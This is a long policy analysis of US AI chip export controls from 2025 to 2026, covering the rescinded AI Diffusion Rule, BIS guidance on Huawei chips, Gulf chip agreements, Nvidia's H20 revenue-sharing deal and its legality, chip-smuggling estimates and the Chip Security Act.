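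The rule would probably have changed where Nvidia's chips went more than how many it sold. As with the earlier controls on China, Nvidia would have lost few sales as long as other customers wanted its chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which strongly supported the rule, argued that AI chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build at full speed both in the United States and overseas. The shortage continued into 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called chip production a "binding constraint" on new data centres.

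Cloud companies had more to lose because they had already chosen sites abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reports that Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably enough to exceed the rule's 7 per cent limit for a single middle-tier country.

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, made a narrower complaint. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the middle tier and the caps. Its own plans fitted the rule fairly well, since more than half of the $80 billion it meant to spend on AI data centres that year would stay in the United States. But it worried that customers in capped countries would no longer trust it to meet their future capacity needs.

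Malaysia stood to lose most. CSIS expected its data centres to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's best chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, half of 3,500 megawatts would power more than a million chips, far above the default cap of 50,000. But Malaysia also illustrated what worried BIS, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

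Anthropic saw the limits on building abroad as a benefit. It pointed out that China had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, and warned that cheap power and foreign subsidies could make the United States dependent on overseas data centres within three to five years. The CSIS figures make this look less urgent. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, more than three quarters was in top-tier countries, and North America's planned capacity was about four times that of either of the next two regions.

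### The allies in the middle tier

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, including Poland, Austria, Greece and the three Baltic states. The day it was released, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission wrote in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a *Joint Statement* published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

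The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that MEPs raised the same problem. The EU lets companies move goods freely between member states, but the rule treated a data centre in Berlin differently from one in Warsaw. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, said the rule also divided NATO. It sent its comment to BIS on 12 May, the day before the announcement.

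CSIS accepts that some friendly governments were less able to prevent diversion, but thinks the tiers were needlessly insulting. A middle-tier country could earn a larger allocation but could not enter the top tier. Defenders of the rule said few of these countries could have become leaders in AI anyway, but CSIS replied that this is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try."

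Two supporters of the rule proposed ways to fix this. Anthropic wanted countries with good security and export controls to be able to change tiers, for example by signing an anti-smuggling agreement with Washington. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, wanted BIS to give priority to countries that screen foreign investment, match American export controls, protect university research and support American foreign policy. Poland could have done well under such criteria, though India might not have, given its tradition of non-alignment. FDD's comment is dated 15 May, two days after BIS dropped the rule.

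### Would buyers have turned to China?

Microsoft called the rule a potential "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", because countries that could not rely on American chips would look for other suppliers. It compared the danger to the quick rise of Chinese companies in 5G phone networks a decade earlier.

Huawei had little to sell those countries in 2025. CSIS put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing. Anthropic calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Huawei also could not make enough chips for its customers in China.

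The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a cap that expired in 2027 could still have influenced what countries built in the 2030s. CSIS thought middle-tier countries might together develop cheaper chips and software that were good enough for most purposes and did not depend on Washington, rather than turn to China immediately. The rule also gave them a reason to prefer open models, because it did not control their weights, and China was the largest contributor of such models.

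### Paperwork, small orders and smuggling

CSIS counted 19 requirements that an American cloud company would have had to meet to win approval to build data centers worldwide. BIS would have had to check that the company met them. Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed about the caps, but both asked for more money for BIS. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), which supported the rule's aims, urged the government to make any new version simple enough to enforce. FDD, by contrast, wanted to extend the cybersecurity standards to contractors and nearby infrastructure.

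The supporters also disagreed about small orders. Anthropic wanted to lower the licence-free limit of 1,700 H100s, which it valued at about $40 million, because a smuggler could stay under it by setting up many small companies. CNAS wanted small orders to stay easy so that people around the world would build on American chips. It would have kept something like the caps for countries it thought rich enough to overtake the United States, naming Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

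Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. One of its main examples was a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea. They were worth $12 million in all, or about $226 each, so they cannot have been advanced AI chips. Its example of processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump involved ordinary Intel ones. The better evidence was a Singapore prosecution over $390 million of servers, and the reports of $100 million smuggling networks that Allen had also cited. Those sums are large enough to justify tracking chips in third countries, but they do not show that every country needed a cap.

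Anthropic and CNAS agreed that the government should not suspend the rule while revising it. Both expected Chinese buyers to use any gap to stockpile chips.

### BIS stops enforcing the rule but does not repeal it

BIS had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In its press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

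BIS promised a replacement but set no date in the release. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* reported it would come in four to six weeks, and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* suggested it might become part of tariff negotiations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), Crowell & Moring expected it to favour the Gulf states, South-East Asia, India and Israel.

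Crowell & Moring also wrote that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule, but BIS had not done so. An American agency repeals a regulation by issuing another one, usually after asking for comments. Until it does, the old regulation remains law, even if officials choose not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that companies could in practice return to the rules that applied before January.

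A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Warren's request. The Commerce Department said that it had only begun the repeal process with the press release and had not yet taken the further steps. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted this but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a new rule, because it applied to every exporter and changed what they had to do from then on. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress can vote it down. BIS had not done so, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

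GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the practical effect was on companies' legal risk. Suppose an American distributor shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish company without a licence in June 2025. The regulations required one, but BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement. Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory do so until June 2030. The press release would give the distributor a good defence, but a repeal would have protected it better.

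### Huawei's chips "anywhere in the world"

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. They explain how BIS interprets existing regulations but are not regulations themselves. The most far-reaching was the *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which concerned Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service a product if they know that someone broke American export rules in making or supplying it. BIS applied the prohibition to any Chinese-designed chip above the thresholds it had written for American exports. The Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

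A Chinese company that designs such a chip probably uses American software, and the factory that makes it probably uses equipment based on American technology. In BIS's view, that brings the chip under American rules even if it never leaves China. The designer then needs a licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory needs another to send back the finished chips. Without those licences, the chip is the product of a violation, and anyone who knows this and uses the chip commits another violation. BIS told users to ask their suppliers for proof of both licences. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it.

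The first version of the press release, quoted by Engadget, said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. The later version only warns companies about "the risks of using" Chinese chips. The wording had probably changed by 16 May, when Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted an updated release. The later wording matches the guidance, which sets up a presumption that a company can try to rebut.

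The new wording did not change the law. Crowell & Moring thought the guidance still amounted to a ban, for foreigners as well as Americans, because the presumption would be so hard to overcome. BIS has little power over a Chinese company that uses Ascend chips in China, but much more over a Malaysian data centre that also wants Nvidia chips, or a bank that finances one. The guidance therefore partly replaced a requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which would have made the largest foreign buyers show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips. It also partly addressed Microsoft's warning by making Huawei a riskier alternative.

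### Training models for Chinese companies

The second document, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dealt with Chinese companies that use chips in other countries. According to the press release, it warned about both training and inference of Chinese models, but its text covers only training.

A supplier may need a licence to sell chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will train models for a company based in China and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to a data centre that starts using its existing chips for such training, and to an American who helps with it. An ordinary shopping assistant trained in Malaysia for a Chinese company would not meet the second condition.

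"Knowledge" here includes having good reason to know, and BIS warned companies not to avoid finding out. It also said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Crowell & Moring compared this to a secondary sanction, a penalty for dealing with someone a country has sanctioned. A cautious cloud company might therefore refuse business that was legal.

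National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* compared the government to someone who throws out a working toaster before buying a new one. It argued that once BIS repealed the rule, no export control would restrict renting chips over the internet. CNAS had foreseen this problem and suggested that if the government gave up the rule's controls on model weights, it should at least make cloud companies check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model.

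### Signs of diversion

The third document, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 warning signs and seven checks. The warning signs include a buyer of many chips that gives a home address, has almost no presence online, will not say where its parent company is based, or shares an address with a company on the Entity List. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered.

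Some of the signs are too broad to be much use. The first is a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the second is a customer that had received some but then bought many more. Together they cover almost every company that joined the AI boom, which began with ChatGPT in November 2022.

BIS told sellers to look hardest at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, roughly four times the Diffusion Rule's yearly limit for small orders. BIS said sellers should also ask the data centre for written confirmation, and ideally visit it or send an auditor. A&O Shearman notes that skipping these checks is not an offence, but that BIS could treat it as evidence that a seller chose not to know. BIS would have reviewed large sales before shipment under the Diffusion Rule, but in most countries it now relied on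 sellers to do so.

### The Gulf agreements

The October 2023 rule still required licences for exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, as Baker McKenzie explained. Companies there needed US permission to buy chips that a Polish company could now buy without limit, so the Trump administration could use the licences in bargaining.

On 13 May Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its Blackwell-generation GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Two days later, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help run it.

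Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Five years of imports would total 2.5 million chips, or one for every two kilowatts of the campus's capacity, so the two plans are roughly consistent. In return, the UAE promised to prevent diversion, to bring its security rules closer to American ones, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

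The table converts these numbers into H100s, using CSIS's estimate that 13,200 GB300s would have used up the whole default cap of 50,000 H100s.

| | GB300s | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: default cap for a country, 2025–2027 | 13,200 | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: ceiling for one vetted company, end of 2025 | 26,400 | 100,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: ceiling for one vetted company, 2027 | 84,400 | 320,000 |
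| Humain's first purchase | 18,000 | 68,000 |
| G42's reported share, each year | 100,000 | 379,000 |
| The UAE's reported total, each year | 500,000 | 1.9 million |

Humain's first purchase would have exceeded Saudi Arabia's default cap, but the rule could have allowed it if Humain had passed BIS's vetting as a validated end user. G42's share would have exceeded the 2027 ceiling in a single year. The American companies would also have had difficulty staying within the 7 per cent limit. If four of them had split their share equally, each would have put the equivalent of 379,000 H100s a year into the UAE, and would have needed the equivalent of 5.4 million worldwide to cover the first year alone.

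Only two weeks earlier, CNAS had advised keeping limits on these two countries. FDD worried that China was paying for AI research at Gulf universities and could reach American technology through them. The Emirati promise to invest in the United States addresses part of Anthropic's concern about data centres moving abroad, but it does not increase the supply of chips. While chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American data centres.

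The licences came slowly and covered much smaller numbers. In November 2025 Microsoft said the government had let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s, to the UAE. The 7 per cent limit would have allowed that to any company with about 270,000 H100s worldwide. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, if they met security and reporting requirements. That was a third more than the Diffusion Rule would have let a vetted company hold at the end of 2025, but less than the 170,000 it would have allowed from April 2026.

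## July to September 2025: the H20 returns for a share of revenue

On 14 July 2025, three months after the H20 ban, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license sales of the chip to China, according to AP News' *Nvidia to resume highly desired AI computer chip sales to China* (2025). AMD received similar clearance for its MI308. The licence requirement stayed in force, so the government could still choose the buyers or stop approving sales. It issued the first licences in August, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few of the chips reached China.

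### Why the administration changed its mind

The approval was part of a trade deal that Washington and Beijing had reached earlier in the year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). China had been holding back rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need for motors and electronics. The clearest exchange involved chip-design software rather than the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS told makers of the software in May that they needed licences to sell in China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports.

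In April the government had justified the H20 ban by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A supply of magnets did not reduce that risk, so officials also had to argue that the sales were safe, or even useful.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in an interview that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" chip. The Congressional Research Service cites the interview in describing the view that sales would make Chinese companies more reliant on American suppliers. Jensen Huang had promoted the same idea, saying he wanted the world to build on an "American tech stack" and comparing this to the dominance of the dollar, according to ABS News Service's *Nvidia Says U.S. Has Lifted Restrictions on A.I. Chip Sales to China* (2025).

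Competition from Huawei was also Huang's main argument against the ban. President Trump made a similar argument on 11 August, when he called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had the same thing under another name. Nvidia warned that America "cannot repeat 5G", the phone technology in which Huawei had taken the lead.

The two views of the chip are hard to reconcile, because an obsolete chip with a ready Chinese substitute would not keep anyone dependent on Nvidia. The H20 was closer to a chip good enough to keep customers away from Huawei, since Huawei could not make enough chips to replace it for serving AI models to users. A chip that good would also add to China's computing power.

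China might not have stayed dependent on US chips for long either. The Congressional Research Service points out that China already had a policy of technological self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese ones catch up. Given that record, Nvidia could expect to keep its Chinese customers only until Huawei could supply them.

Five Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Lutnick about the decision on 28 July, ten days after the Republican John Moolenaar had done so. Former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over its export controls. If China can win back a chip by withholding magnets, it has a reason to withhold something else. By 10 August China was reportedly asking for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the component Huawei needed most, as part of a trade deal, though it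 might have asked for this even without the H20 decision.

### Fifteen per cent of revenue

The government started reviewing H20 applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, dates the payment agreement to 6 August and the first licences to 8 August. Trump told reporters on 11 August that Huang had asked him to allow the sales and that he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something." He first asked for 20 per cent, and Huang talked him down to 15.

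BIS seems to have had little part in the deal. Export Compliance Daily reports that some BIS career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news. One BIS official said that the licences did not list the payment among their conditions.

The companies were to pay 15 per cent of revenue, not profit, so the government would receive $1,800 on an H20 that sold for $12,000. At Nvidia's overall gross margin that quarter, 72.4 per cent, the payment would be about a fifth of gross profit. Nvidia could easily accept this because it had already written off much of its H20 stock. In late August it told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, according to AlphaStreet. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

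Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 27 August that the government had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent of the revenue and had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned in a securities filing that a request for part of its revenue could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

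Nvidia's later filings show how little came of the plan. In its report for the quarter to October, Nvidia (2025) wrote that officials now expected "15% or more" of revenue from licensed sales of its products, where the August version had mentioned 15 per cent and only the H20. There was still no regulation. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats this and puts total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. The government's share would therefore have been:

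$60 million × 0.15 = $9 million

In each of these filings, Nvidia says officials expected the share but does not report paying it. If it did pay, it probably paid close to $9 million, a small fraction of what the government might have collected in one quarter.

### The case against selling licences

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that if the chips endangered national security, the government should ban them instead of making money from them. A payment to the Treasury does not change what a Chinese buyer can do with an H20. Trump reasoned that Nvidia was getting something valuable and ought to give something back. That could justify charging for a licence that was safe to grant, but it does not help anyone decide whether granting the licence was safe.

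Moolenaar objected to the precedent. Thea Kendler, who had overseen export licensing under President Biden, said that as far as she knew nobody had done this before and that such a deal "doesn't belong in national security". Peter Harrell, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, expected agencies to approve harmful exports "because they want the cash". Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser now at a trade association, asked how the government would keep licensing objective. Several agencies normally review these applications, and it was unclear what they could still decide after the president had settled the price.

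In Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid for Cut of Chip Revenue Risks 'Dangerous World'* (2025), the former trade negotiator Stephen Olson said that calling the revenue-sharing deal "unprecedented" would be an understatement. Some lawyers for other exporters wondered whether a company could now pay for permission to sell to a buyer on the Entity List.

### Was the payment legal?

The most direct legal obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act, which bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), 2023). No court appears to have interpreted this ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which mainly concerns the 25 per cent charge Trump later introduced for the H200.

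The government could argue that the payment was a separate deal, since BIS did not write it into the licences. But "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and Trump said he had asked for the money because he was releasing Nvidia from the restrictions. Kendler thought the legal authority was "murky" even for a side deal.

Another objection is that only Congress can impose taxes. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that the Supreme Court distinguishes between fees that cover the cost of a government service and charges that raise money. The 15 per cent payment looks much more like a tax than a fee. BIS might do the same work on an application to export $1 million of chips as on one for $1 billion, but the payments would be $150,000 and $150 million. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, wants companies and states to sue.

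The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids Congress itself to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports in 1998, even though Congress had called it a user fee. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the Nvidia payment was clearly not a user fee and that he could not see what it was if not a tax.

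This argument is harder to apply to the H20 because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia can ship it to China without it entering the United States. Dong acknowledges that some court decisions apply the clause only to goods leaving the United States, and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers the constitutional claim weaker for such chips, but notes that the ban on licence fees applies wherever they ship from. The fee ban is therefore the stronger ground for challenging the H20 deal.

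Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but their consent probably does not remove the fee ban, because the ban limits what the government may charge. Companies may give the government money, and a real gift is neither a tax nor a fee. The argument that the payments were gifts would be fairly strong if Nvidia had received its licences before offering a share. By the Tax Policy Center's dates, however, the agreement came first, and Nvidia could not legally ship H20s to China without a licence.

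### Who could sue

The companies' consent matters more for who would sue. Harrell did not expect Nvidia or AMD to challenge a deal they had accepted. The Congressional Research Service adds that chipmakers might gain nothing by winning, because the government could then refuse the licences.

Anyone else would need standing to sue, which means showing a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court ruling could repair. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs. Huawei could lose sales to Nvidia, American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who now rent chips abroad, and American AI developers could face stronger Chinese competitors. Other buyers might wait longer or pay more for scarce chips. A state that taxes Nvidia's profits could claim lost tax revenue, since the payment would reduce those profits.

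Most of these plaintiffs are harmed by the licences, not by the 15 per cent payment. If a court cancelled only the payment, Nvidia could still sell H20s, and Huawei would be no better off. Dong replies that Trump's remarks suggest he would not have allowed the sales without the money, so the harm results from the illegal condition. But the government had promised licences on 14 July, more than three weeks before the payment agreement. A court could infer that the government would have issued them anyway, or it could conclude from the delay that the money was decisive. States do not have this problem, because the payment itself would reduce their revenue, though the loss on $9 million would be tiny.

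The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear who might have standing to sue. The only case it mentioned was a suit that two Nvidia shareholders filed in Delaware in January over the H200 arrangement. They relied on the fee ban but asked only to see company records.

### China discourages buyers

On 31 July, before the licences arrived, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider control or spy on the chip. Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors and links the accusation to bills in Congress that would require tracking features in exported chips. The H20 was on sale before those bills were introduced, so they were not evidence that it had a backdoor, but they gave Chinese officials a plausible reason to worry about later chips.

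On 12 August, the day after Trump confirmed the 15 per cent deal, Bloomberg reported that China was urging companies to avoid the H20. By 18 September China had effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Three days earlier, China's antitrust regulator had announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips. The regulator had set conditions on Nvidia's treatment of those customers in 2020, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia had weakened the chips to comply with American law, and doing so now exposed it to penalties in China.

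Security may not have been China's main motive. The Congressional Research Service calls the concerns about the H20 "purported" and suggests that China might use them to obtain technical information or more advanced chips. The blacklisting of a second chip would be consistent with holding out for better ones, but also with reserving the market for Chinese suppliers. Nvidia says that officials encouraged its customers to buy from Chinese competitors, and that a government plan endorsed new efficiency standards for data centres that could exclude its products.

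Chinese companies had rushed to order the H20 before the ban, and their demand could not have disappeared by August. But the Chinese government was apparently willing to let them go without some computing power for a time, even if Washington permitted the sales. The American argument about dependence had left out this possibility.

### H20 sales after the reversal

Nvidia's filings give H20 sales for each quarter of its 2026 financial year, which ended in January 2026.

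| Quarter ending | H20 sales | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Mostly Chinese companies, before the ban |
| July 2025 | about $650 million | One customer outside China |
| October 2025 | about $50 million | Chinese companies with licensed orders |
| January 2026 | about $10 million | Chinese companies with licensed orders |

The last amount is the difference between two rounded totals, so it is approximate. The July sale is surprising because Nvidia had said in May that the H20 had no market outside China. Nvidia (2025) did not name the customer. The sale let the company recover $180 million of its earlier write-down.

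At $12,000 each, $60 million buys about 5,000 H20s, less than half a per cent of the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had ordered before the ban. Nvidia had told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if conditions improved, and October's sales were a fortieth of the lower figure. Sales were low partly because the American government had licensed only some customers. But Nvidia must have had enough licences to sell more than it did, or it could not have given investors that range.

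Too few H20s reached China after the reversal to test whether selling them would keep Chinese developers on American technology. The sales also did little to increase China's computing power, as critics had feared they would. In its annual report, Nvidia blames American export controls for shutting it out of China's data-centre market. Elsewhere in the report it gives a fuller explanation, that it could not make a competitive chip that both governments would approve. Nvidia's forecast of $91 billion in revenue for the quarter to July 2026 assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

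## From May 2025: bills to track chips after export

On 8 May 2025, five days before BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters check where their AI chips ended up and require the chips to have some means of verifying their location. Licensing rules govern the sale of a chip but do little if the buyer then secretly ships it to China. By November 2026 a House committee had approved a milder version of the bill by 42 votes to none, and Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Nvidia had meanwhile begun to require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

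### How smugglers get chips into China

Smugglers often use a shell company, typically in South-East Asia, to buy servers that it may lawfully own and then send them on to China under false paperwork. The manufacturer sees only the first sale, which looks ordinary. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) traces this route through four federal cases since 2025, which together involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and notes that BIS's budget for policing the trade is a fraction of that amount.

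Some smugglers buy inside the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. It said some buyers had claimed the chips were for American customers, and that workers in US warehouses had then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. No export rule applied to the original sale, because the chips were supposedly staying in the country.

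The largest case became public in March 2026. Prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They alleged that the group had set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to fool inspectors. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's servers works out at about $32,000 a chip, and at that price:

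$2.5 billion ÷ $32,000 ≈ 78,000 chips

This is an upper limit, because some of the servers may have stayed in South-East Asia. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) reports that a court later convicted a Super Micro contractor of smuggling, but the article does not clearly separate that conviction from an indictment over more than $300 million of servers.

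### Estimates of the trade

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Less than two years later, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because little of the evidence is firm.

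A large increase is believable. Until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, so they had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. After that, the best legal chip was the much slower H20. CNAS also notes that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that smugglers have rarely faced penalties.

Later reporting fits the middle of the range better than the bottom. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), which supports the bill, cites a Financial Times figure of more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips smuggled in three months of 2025. At $32,000 each, that is about 31,000 chips, or 125,000 a year at the same rate. The true number could be lower, since smuggled chips tend to sell at a premium.

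Nvidia disputed that the problem was serious. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By October 2026 the company was instead calling the diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" next to China's own computing power. One way to test that is to compare smuggled chips with legal imports. If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, each did the arithmetic of nearly seven H20s, and the median estimate for 2024 is equivalent to:

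140,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 930,000 H20s

Nvidia made about a million H20s that year, so smuggling may have added almost as much computing power as all legal H20 sales. The lowest estimate, 10,000 smuggled chips, would equal only about 67,000 H20s. "Insignificant" is therefore fair for 2024 only if the true number was close to that estimate.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every controlled AI chip, and on every computer containing one, before it is exported, moved between foreign countries or transferred to a new owner within a foreign country. The text prescribes no method beyond "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Chips already abroad would need no verification until someone resold or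 moved them, and smugglers would be unlikely to ask permission before doing so.

Within the same 180 days, Commerce would have to require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, that another user had it, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to falsify the location check. The clause refers to people who have received "a license or other authorization", but after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a seller needed no licence to ship H100s to Malaysia or Singapore. On a plain reading, the duty to report would therefore have missed some of the smugglers' main routes.

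Commerce and the Defense Department would also have a year to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering, ways to verify what kind of work a chip is doing, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them or switching them off. The study would have to estimate the cost of each method, any loss of performance, any new security weaknesses and the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. Commerce would then have two more years to require whatever it judged appropriate.

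The bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Its opening section states the hope that better detection of smuggling will allow "increased flexibility in export controls", so that exporters could make larger and faster shipments to more countries. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, from Tom Cotton's office, likewise presented the bill as a way to expand access to American technology safely.

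### The text gets milder

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors: the Republicans John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood and the Democrats Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, had wanted to go further, telling Reuters that month that regulators should also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Senate bill left that idea to the study of further mechanisms.

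Bill Huizenga drafted an amendment in August 2025 to attach the measure to that year's defence bill, but it did not become law. On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the $2.5 billion case, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0. Huizenga's office said in *UNANIMOUS* that the bill drew on technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry. In June he offered another version as an amendment to the next defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026), which relaxed several of the original requirements.

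| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, company attestations, response-time tests or other methods |
| Products covered | All chips and computers under the advanced-chip controls | Only those meant for data centres |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country |
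| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | First study within two years; Commerce may then require them |
| Waiver | None | Available, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Not all of these changes weaken the bill. The exclusion for products not meant for data centres takes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 out of the bill, which smugglers can buy in shops and which matter less for frontier training. The new reporting clause could cover sales that need no licence, which would close the gap in the original. Commerce could also demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing a chip, not only from licence holders.

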